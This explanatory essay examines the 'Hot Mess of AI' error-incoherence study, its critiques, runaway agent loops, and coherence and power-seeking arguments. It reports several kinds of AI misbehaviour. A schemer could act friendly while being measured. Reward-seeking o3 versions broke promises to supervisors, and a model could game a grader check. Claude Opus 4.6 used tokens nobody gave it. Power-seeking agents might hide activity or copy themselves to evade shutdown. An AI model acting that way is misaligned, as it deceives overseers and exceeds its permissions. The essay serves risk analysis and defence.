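| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
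| 0 or 4, equally often | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two systems have the same squared error but opposite scores. Error-incoherence measures a share of the error, not its size, so even a system that almost never fails can score 1.

Multiple-choice answers have no numerical distance between them, so the researchers used a version based on probabilities. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *f*, its error is −log *f*. The central prediction is the geometric mean of the attempts' probabilities for each option, rescaled to add up to 1. The bias term is the error of that central prediction, and the variance term is the average distance of the attempts from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two terms again add up to the total error.

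For coding tasks, the researchers scored each software test 1 if the agent's code passed and 0 if it failed. They applied the squared-error formulas to these scores, with a target of 1 on every test.

### Thirty attempts at each task

The main models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set.

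The coding experiment most closely resembles the accidents in thin scaffolds. The researchers ran each model 30 times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 15,000 runs per model. The scaffold was a simple loop with command-line access and no specialised tools. Unlike many thin scaffolds, it had hard limits of 250 messages and one hour per task. The researchers scored any run that reached a limit as though the agent had left the code unchanged.

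They also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each model had to make 2,048 moves from each of 4,096 starting points. This tests whether a larger model first learns where to go or how to get there reliably. The models always chose their most likely output, so the variance comes from different starting points rather than repeated attempts at the same task.

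### What changed with length and size

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions for every main model and task type. In the coding experiment, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest. For Qwen3 on GPQA, it rose almost identically across model sizes, although the larger models answered more questions correctly.

Since models reason longer about harder questions, difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question by median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in the two halves. Splitting coding runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

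Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. It rose on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 family but not in Meta's Llama 3. In the optimiser experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, so models learned the right goal before they could reliably follow the steps to reach it.

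Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning does not itself make the answers vary more. An attempt may run long because the model is unsure or stuck, and the same difficulty may make its answer less predictable.

Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, *E*, while bias stayed about the same. If a single attempt has squared bias *B* and variance *V*, error-incoherence after averaging is therefore

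*V* / (*E* × *B* + *V*)

When the bias *B* and the variance *V* are equal, the share of the error due to variance falls from 50% for one attempt to 20% for the average of four and 3% for the average of 32. Averaging 32 attempts cuts the total error by almost half, but more attempts cannot reduce it much further because the bias remains.

### Industrial accidents or a wrong goal?

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues illustrate their conclusion with a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. They consider the result on length their most robust finding. They also warn that coherent pursuit of a badly chosen training goal remains a problem and recommend more research on such goals.

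In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that *The Hot Mess of AI* used the ordinary word "incoherence" for a narrow statistical ratio. The ratio doesn't measure whether a system is confused or ineffective, which is what readers may take "incoherent" to mean. A co-author of the paper agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract still uses "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

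RobertM also argues that the paper emphasised the results in which larger models scored as less coherent. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. An author replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a clear positive relationship. But those two were the 2023 survey and the artificial optimiser, so neither measured how a working language model's errors change with size. The authors' more modest claim, that size does not reliably make errors more consistent, fits the evidence better.

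Another dispute is about whether the measurement would detect a system that hides a harmful aim. An author argued that such a schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome its makers did not want. This is true only if the test includes a situation in which the schemer would act on its aim. RobertM points out that a schemer could look friendly during the measurement and make only a few random errors. A high score would then be no evidence of what it would do later.

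A commenter on the post offered a better defence of the paper, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should usually choose the best action for that goal and so fail consistently. Varied failures are then some evidence against such a goal. The commenter still considered them "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems fair, since the models were from 2025 and the tasks had known answers.

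Two other LessWrong posts question why longer attempts vary more. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answers than a short one. If so, the pattern might be a property of the questions, even when the researchers compare attempts at the same question. That would weaken the case that the study has found something general about how AI systems fail, though it would matter little to someone who only wants to know which runs to distrust.

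*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that varied errors can have three causes. A model may lose track of an instruction it received early in a long run. It may fail to look for information that a single tool call would have returned, as when the PocketOS agent didn't check which environments used the storage volume. Or it may know everything relevant and still choose badly. The post proposes repeating failed runs with the lost instruction placed just before the decision, or with a prompt to seek more information. If either change prevents the failure, there is less reason to blame the model's values. These tests would be more informative than a single score, but the post reports no results from them.

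### Why better models can score as less coherent

The most detailed criticism came in October 2026. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the study's data and found a problem with the multiple-choice measure. When each attempt gives a single letter, error-incoherence for a set of questions is approximately

(answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (wrong answers)

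If a model's most common answer to a question is correct, every wrong answer differs from it, so the error-incoherence for that question is about 1. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore has an error-incoherence of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125, even though both depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts.

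A better model can look less coherent. Suppose a small model makes ten attempts at each of ten questions. It gives the same wrong answer every time on four of them and is right seven times out of ten on each of the other six. A larger model is right nine times out of ten on every question.

| | Departures from usual answer | Wrong answers | Error-incoherence, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 18 | 58 | 0.31 |
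| Large model | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The larger model changes its answer less often and makes far fewer mistakes, but its score is more than three times the small model's because it doesn't make the small model's consistent errors.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The largest models in those two families were therefore more consistent overall, but a larger share of their errors were occasional lapses.

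The coding measure has a similar property. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence on a single test is variance divided by error, which equals *p*, the pass rate. An agent that passes 27 of 30 runs scores 0.9 and one that passes 3 of 30 scores 0.1, although their variance is the same.

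For many tests together, the ratio becomes

sum of *p*(1 − *p*) / sum of (1 − *p*)

This is the probability that a test the agent has failed in one run will pass in a fresh run, if the runs are independent. The study gives each task equal weight, however many tests it has. On this reading, the coding result means that a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed when the agent failed after a long series of actions. This interpretation requires no assumption about the agent's goals.

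The accuracy problem is also less damaging to the finding on length. Models get more questions wrong when they reason for longer. That alone would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rises. Accuracy hardly differed between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The problem mainly undermines the comparison between small and large models.

### Evidence from newer models

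As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole study on newer models. The closest evidence comes from Graham and colleagues, who put 175 questions, 20 times each, to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The questions were either high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. Another model grouped the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

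The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question, so they rarely contradicted themselves. By comparison, a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, that model gave answers describing five incompatible identities. The measure can therefore detect severe inconsistency, but the researchers designed it to count only glaring cases. The models also answered single questions without tools, so the result does not show how consistently they act over hundreds of steps.

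In an experiment described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. Runs of the same configuration began to diverge within the first few percent of their text. They estimated that detecting a 2-point improvement in the success rate takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

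*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models over 1,000 coding runs. Claude varied least between runs, then GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, and the order was the same on a question-answering test with only three tools. Some models seem steadier than others across different kinds of work. Neither experiment separates bias from variance, so neither tests the hot mess theory directly.

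### Scoring a runaway loop

The measure has a more basic problem as a test for goals, because a system without any can get the score one would expect from an AI that single-mindedly pursues a wrong goal. The two-line download script described earlier sends the same request after every failure. If someone runs it 30 times with the file missing, it fails the same way each time. Its variance is zero, so its error-incoherence is zero. Knight Capital's faulty router would score about the same if someone could replay that morning with the same orders.

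In reply to RobertM, one of the paper's authors accepted that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. A commenter added that this hardly matters because the study is about highly capable systems. That is reasonable for the study's question, but accidents in thin scaffolds often involve a capable model in a very simple loop, and the loop itself can make the errors consistent.

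Most runaway loops do not occur on every run. Suppose an agent gets stuck with probability *q*, and each stuck run costs *X* dollars more than it should. The target is an extra cost of zero. The average extra cost is *qX*, so

bias² = *q*²*X*²

variance = *q*(1 − *q*)*X*²

error = *qX*²

and error-incoherence is 1 − *q*. If one request in 1,000 starts an endless loop, the score is 0.999, which looks like random misbehaviour. If a tester sends only the request that triggers the loop, the score is 0, which looks like a steady aim. The program is the same in both cases, and the score depends only on how often the test includes the trigger.

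The result doesn't depend on the amount *X*. If a hard limit cuts the cost of a stuck run from $50,000 to $500, the average loss falls by 99%, but the score doesn't change. Error-incoherence therefore can't show whether a scaffold has become safer in the way that matters most to its owner, which is losing less money on average.

Agents can also fail consistently without aiming to, because a task is too hard for them. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a test of how well coding agents improve software without changing what it does, a simple agent running GPT-4.1 scored 0.0 overall in all five runs. Instructions can also make failures more uniform. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a LessWrong post, notes that a vague prompt may lead a model to fall back on the same generic behaviour each time, which can be systematically wrong.

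### A steady goal with changing methods

A system can also have a steady goal and behave differently each time. A commenter on RobertM's post made this point about games in general. For example, a good rock-paper-scissors player wants to win every round, so they choose at random, playing each move about a third of the time. Scoring these moves against a single "correct" one would give high variance, even though the variation serves the goal.

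The measured variance depends on what the researcher records. Suppose an agent always tries to get a paid API key, and finds it in a settings file in some runs, in an old log in others, and by asking a colleague in the rest. The results vary if the researcher records where the key came from, but are identical if the researcher records only whether the agent obtained one. The study mostly scored final answers and test results, which avoids some of this problem, but in an open-ended task somebody first has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

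| | Same result each time | Results vary |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent goal | A script that repeats a failed download | An agent that occasionally deletes the wrong volume |
| Coherent goal | An agent that always takes the same route to a dataset | A game player who mixes moves to stay unpredictable |

Repeating one task can separate the columns of this table but not the rows. A coherent goal has to predict choices across different situations, so testing for one requires changing the situation, for instance by blocking the usual route or removing the reward. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports this distinction with evidence that an agent can behave consistently within a task without following a common strategy across tasks. The proposed reruns of the PocketOS accident, with the token removed or the volume clearly labelled, would test that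 agent's goals better than 30 identical reruns.

### Using the result for thin scaffolds

The study suggests that one successful trial of an agent loop on a long job is poor evidence that the next will succeed. Two runs of the same agent with the same instructions can end very differently, as the Vending-Bench results also showed. Owners should therefore test long jobs several times and pay particular attention to runs that last longer than usual.

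Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent behaviour to be obvious at every stage of development, which would make it less surprising than a hidden goal. This seems too optimistic for rare failures, which 30 trials would probably miss.

The coding experiment did not directly test runaway loops, because its hard limits prevented them. If an agent got stuck and reached the 250-message limit in all 30 runs, it would count as a consistent failure, since the researchers would record the same unchanged code each time. The experiment also did not compare scaffolds, so it can't show whether the variation came from the model alone or whether better records and checks would have reduced it.

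The finding on averaging is also hard to apply to agents that act on the world. Averaging 32 answers to a question carries little risk, but an agent that makes 32 attempts to rent a set of servers could leave its owner with 32 sets. Hägele and colleagues also point out that an agent usually can't reset the world between attempts. A scaffold could instead ask the model for several proposed tool calls and carry out only the most common one. This would reduce occasional mistakes, such as a wrong guess about which volume to delete, but would require several model calls per step.

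Such a vote would do little about a false belief already in the history, because all the proposals would start from the same text and probably share the mistake. In Vending-Bench, five copies of the model that had all read that the business had closed might well have agreed to write to the FBI. In the study's terms, the false belief has become a bias, which averaging does not change.

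## Does risk analysis centred on coherent goals overlook these accidents?

The best-known arguments about danger from advanced AI concern a system that plans ahead, pursues a goal its makers did not intend, and gains power because power helps with almost any goal. Knight Capital's router did none of this and still lost the firm more than $460 million. Analysts who look only for wrong goals might therefore miss accidents like Knight's. Whether they do depends partly on why they expect advanced systems to have goals.

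### Why a wrong goal could be dangerous

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. One example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot built only to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could then play no more games, which is a very bad outcome by its own measure. It will also try to take computing power and other resources that would improve its play. Nobody has to program either tendency, because both follow from the goal.

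Chess programs have long been far better than any human player without trying to stop their owners from switching them off. This is weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, which is about systems that can predict the wider effects of their actions. An ordinary chess program represents only the board and the pieces, so it cannot plan to protect its power cable.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. Observers could then predict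 something about an agent without knowing its final goal. Bostrom adds that an agent with no easy way to acquire resources may not find the effort worthwhile.

One of Bostrom's footnotes describes something close to a runaway loop. After an agent meets its modest goal of making 32 paperclips, it could keep testing whether it really has 32 good ones, gaining less from each test. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt, each test halves the doubt, and success is worth $1,000. The third test is then worth $1.25 and the fourth about 63 cents. The agent stops after three tests if each costs $1, but never stops if tests are free and it has nothing better to do.

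From the outside, this could look like an agent loop without a hard limit, but the two respond differently when conditions change. Bostrom's agent stops testing once tests carry a penalty, whereas Power Peg, the old code in Knight's router, kept sending orders whatever they cost. Bostrom's agent would also have a reason to prevent anyone from interrupting it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this kind of concern into an argument with six premises, each conditional on those before it. By 2070:

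1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful tasks, make plans, and understand what gaining power would achieve.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
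5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the combined probability at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. These are personal estimates, and Carlsmith calls the first "highly-unstable".

### Paying to go in circles

The arguments so far assume that a capable system has a fairly consistent goal. One reason to expect this is that an agent with conflicting preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap for onion and another for mushroom,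 which leaves them with the slice they started with and one penny less.

Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice is strictly better. An agent that avoids all such losses will behave as if it assigned every outcome a consistent number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much more intelligent than people, they may not be able to spot its remaining lapses.

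The pizza customer behaves much like a runaway loop. A program that made the same three swaps four times a second would lose $144 an hour and gain nothing. Omohundro gives a similar example in his talk, about travelling between three cities, and warns that circular preferences can "use up all your resources". These writers therefore noticed that a system can do damage by repeating a cycle of actions. They expected more capable systems to stop doing this, because competitors would exploit the weakness and a self-improving system would look for and remove such faults.

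Coherence arguments may not apply to a simple agent loop. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that they apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. A script that retries a failed download has no such preferences, so it is under no pressure to become coherent.

A better model may not help either if the program around it causes the loop. In the $47,000 conversation, each agent could have had consistent preferences and answered every message sensibly, because the trouble came from how somebody had connected them. Omohundro also notes that irrational behaviour by a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational.

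### No theorem guarantees a goal

Critics also question whether coherence would imply a goal at all. Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour whatever maximises some utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

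The system gets the highest possible score, 1, at every step by doing whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. The download script is another example, since it scores 1 for every retry. Predicting what a system will do next therefore requires knowing something about its utility function, beyond the fact that the system maximises one.

Shah points out that Omohundro's paper assumes goals, because it defines an artificial intelligence as a system that has them. The paper may still be right about such systems. Shah disputes only the claim that intelligence alone implies a goal, and leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

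Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that an agent risks pursuing dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley found that none of them does. The most famous, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't involve dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does involve them, but it assumes two of the axioms.

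Thornley mainly disputes the completeness axiom, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. It probably wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences.

An agent with a gap seems easy to exploit, because it might trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it never makes the second trade. If it also knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, the rule never forces it to act against its preferences.

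The rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, so in a thin scaffold, coherence depends partly on record-keeping. The scaffold may lose that information when it shortens the history, and the agent could then accept the bad trade even though its preferences haven't changed.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that any behaviour can count as coherent. For example, someone who buys a round trip ends up back home with less money, but the airline has not exploited them if they wanted the journey. As its title indicates, it replies to Shah that the arguments still imply a push towards goals, even if they prove nothing.

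Training is the most concrete source of such a push. Developers usually score a model on results, and a model that goes in circles gets fewer results, so training makes this behaviour rarer. But training can only discourage loops that occur during training. If every training episode ends within 200 steps, the scores don't directly measure what the model would do at step 20,000.

### The charge in four premises

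The charge against goal-centred analysis is that:

1. It derives severe harm from the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.
2. Some serious accidents need no such goal.
3. Tests for hidden goals would not reveal the conditions that lead to these accidents.
4. Such accidents could become severe enough to matter in planning for advanced AI.

If all four are true, anyone who relies on goal-centred analysis alone will leave a serious risk out.

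Premise 1 describes some writers more accurately than others. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. His argument needs a system that makes plans and understands power, and such a system could still be inconsistent in many ways. Bostrom doubts that agents will remove every inconsistency, because an agent that never bets has little to lose from beliefs a bookmaker could exploit.

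These writers also did not claim to cover every danger. Carlsmith describes his subject as "a very specific type of worry" and notes that there are many others. The criticism is therefore unfair to him, though it may apply to a reader who takes the six premises as a complete list of what could go wrong.

One good example is enough to support premise 2, and Power Peg is one. The PocketOS deletion would be a poor one, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent broke its rules in pursuit of its task. A better objection is that such examples are out of date. If training gives newer systems steadier goals, the accidents of the next few years may look more like Carlsmith's scenario than Knight's accident.

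### Evidence that training steadies a model's aims

The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It examines whether this training teaches models to do what the automated grader scores highly rather than what the people they are supposed to serve want.

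This is hard to measure because the same behaviour usually satisfies both the grader and OpenAI's leadership, so the researchers created a conflict between them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that each copy could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

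They did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

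When the grader supposedly rewarded task completion, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the earlier version and nearly 70 times as high in the later one.

The researchers also used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. For each feature *f*, they compared how often the model used it when the grader preferred it and another authority did not, with how often it did so when the preferences were reversed:

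gap = logit *R*(grader prefers *f*) − logit *R*(other authority prefers *f*)

Here *R* is the rate at which the model uses the feature, and logit *R* is log(*R* / (1 − *R*)). The logarithm matters because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. Gaps between other authorities changed much less.

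The documents had to describe two authorities at once, because when they described only one, the models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. In a test on short Python tasks, the method with two authorities correctly identified whom each of three models had been built to please. The researchers put the beliefs into training documents because models sometimes treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

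These results are stronger evidence of an aim than the consistency of a model's errors, because the researchers changed the situation and could predict in which direction a reward-seeking model's behaviour would shift. They still fall short of showing a coherent goal. The tests covered only coding, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a given setting, which may not carry over to others. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. o3 is a 2025 model, and the researchers studied a version without the safety training that a released model receives.

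Even so, Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with further training, because working out what the grader will reward is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. Training on a wider range of tasks, the usual remedy for unwanted behaviour, may not remove reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too, so the training won't penalise it.

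This is a good reason to study goals, but a weaker reason to expect fewer runaways, because a model with a steadier goal can still run in a scaffold that lacks a necessary limit. A steadier goal could even weaken one of the checks. Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a second model to decide whether the work is finished. A model that aims to satisfy its grader might learn to produce incorrect work that passes this check, and the loop would then end on time with a false result.

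### What a test for goals would miss

Suppose a company runs a model inside `while True` and someone applies Højmark and colleagues' test to the model. The result would be the same if the company had added a limit of 50 steps, because the test examines the model's choices and the limit is in the scaffold. No one could apply the test to Power Peg, because the router had no beliefs to change. Analysing the code, as Hou and colleagues' detector does, would find both faults but reveal nothing about a model's aims.

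Nobody designed these tests to find missing limits. Ordinary software testing should do that, so premise 3 is hardly a criticism of the tests. The practical problem is who does the ordinary testing. The company that trains a model usually tests it before release, in scaffolds it chooses. A customer may then put the model in another scaffold and add passwords, tools and a payment method, and the company may never see that combination.

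Premise 3 is also too strong if it covers everything that developers test before release. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used access tokens that nobody had given it for the job. The finding was useful whether the cause was a general aim or a series of local decisions, because in either case the owner should keep unrelated tokens out of the agent's reach.

### How bad it can get when nothing resists

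The main objection is to premise 4. Carlsmith argues that losing control of a power-seeking agent differs in kind from an ordinary technical failure. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage "remains passive". Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. A capable agent that wanted power would work against the people trying to contain it, and it might be more skilled than they are.

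A rough formula shows how much this matters. If a system does damage at a rate *r* and it takes people a time *T* to stop it, then

loss ≈ *r* × *T*

For Knight, *r* was about $10 million a minute and *T* was 45 minutes. When a system doesn't resist being stopped, *T* depends only on how soon people notice the problem and work out how to turn it off. An agent that hides or copies itself can make *T* longer, and one that gains resources can raise *r*. A loop without a goal may also speed up, as when an agent keeps renting servers, but it stops growing when it reaches a quota or the account runs out of money, and it doesn't look for another account.

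Carlsmith's fourth premise sets a damage threshold of $1 trillion, which is more than 2,000 times what Knight lost and 20 million times the cost of the $50,000 ledger run. At the rate Knight was losing money, it would have gone bankrupt on the first day, and losing $1 trillion would have taken 68 days.

So the objection is right that a single runaway loop could not cause a catastrophe on Carlsmith's scale, but it does not show that such accidents are easy to stop or always minor. At PocketOS, *T* hardly mattered, because one request did the damage before anyone could have intervened. At Knight, an attempt to fix the fault spread it to seven more servers. At AWS in October 2025, the outage continued long after engineers had repaired the original fault. The engineers at Knight and AWS met no resistance, but they didn't know at first which action would help.

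Stopping a system can also harm people who depend on it, as customers depended on Knight's router. As companies hand more work to agents, they will more often have to choose between that harm and the harm of letting a faulty system run.

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, helps to explain why a passive failure can be so hard to contain. Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems such as nuclear power plants. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that operators cannot foresee. The other is tight coupling, where events follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident even if everyone does their job, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

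The AWS outage fits this description well. Few people would have guessed that an empty address record could stop new servers from starting for hours after it was fixed. A company that connects dozens of agents to shared databases and to each other is building a system with the same two properties.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer, is more hopeful. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats accidents as failures of control. A safe system has constraints that must always hold, someone or something that enforces them, and feedback that arrives in time. If nothing enforces a necessary constraint, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Knight had many controls, but none capped the firm's total exposure. The DN42 agent's operator got feedback through card charges, but it came about a day late.

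For thin scaffolds, Leveson's view seems more useful than Perrow's. Perrow's warning about added complexity applies to elaborate safeguards, such as a second agent that supervises the first, but much less to a counter that stops the run after 200 steps. His view is still a good guide to what may happen when many agents, each with its own sensible limit, share a service.

Neither theory shows that an agent without coherent goals could permanently disempower humanity by accident. That would probably require the same fault in a great many important systems at once, and the failure of every backup. A shared fault is possible because companies rely on a small number of models and frameworks, but no accident so far has come close to this scale. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for large financial losses and long outages, and for deaths if agents come to control medical or industrial equipment,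 but it is weak for existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes can reasonably focus more on wrong goals.

They would still want some of the same controls, because several are useful against both dangers, though not equally:

| Control | Agent stuck in a loop | Agent that seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit enforced outside the agent | Ends the run at the limit | Ends the run, but the agent may have found another account |
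| Token that works for one task only | Prevents mistakes elsewhere | Slows the agent until it finds a broader token |
| Alert to a person | Works if the damage is slow | The agent may hide its activity |
| Test for hidden goals | Has no effect | May reveal the aim before release |

The right-hand column is harder to satisfy, but an owner who builds controls strong enough for it gets protection against both.

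### Whether anyone already covers these accidents

AI safety research has always covered more than power-seeking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from poor design. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions cover only the cleaning. Another is a robot that experiments with a wet mop and an electrical outlet. Neither accident requires the robot to have a hidden aim or a plan to gain power.

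Security guidance comes closest to naming runaway loops. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry is mostly about hostile or excessive use, including attacks meant to run up the owner's bill, but its remedies, such as rate limits, timeouts and a cap on total actions, also work against accidental overuse. OWASP's separate list for agents includes "cascading failures", in which one fault spreads from agent to agent.

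*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) discusses feedback between agents under the term "destabilising dynamics" and cites the 2010 flash crash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, treats unreliable behaviour separately from loss of control. It notes that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm.

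The 2025 safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind centred on capabilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as helping someone make biological weapons or automating AI research. Google DeepMind's also covered reasoning that might allow a model to undermine human control. None of these categories includes a customer's failure to set a spending limit. The omission is defensible, since the frameworks are meant for the most severe harms and a company can't inspect every scaffold its customers write.

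| Work | Closest category | What it offers against runaway loops |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accidents from poor design | Research problems and proposed experiments |
| OWASP's list for language models | Unbounded consumption | Rate limits, timeouts and caps on actions |
| OWASP's list for agents | Cascading failures | Quotas and circuit breakers |
| Hammond and colleagues | Destabilising dynamics | Research directions and policy proposals |
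| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Unreliable behaviour | A summary of evidence, with no requirements |
| Company frameworks, 2025 | Catastrophic capabilities | Tests and safeguards for models, not for customers' scaffolds |

The criticism that risk analysis overlooks these accidents is therefore only partly right. Security specialists have named much of the problem and published sensible remedies, and writers who focus on wrong goals mostly said that they were leaving other dangers aside. But OWASP's advice is voluntary, so a developer can leave a hard limit out of an agent loop and may first learn of the problem from the cloud bill. US brokers, by contrast, have had to keep a hard limit on their exposure since 2011, and the SEC fined Knight for not having one.
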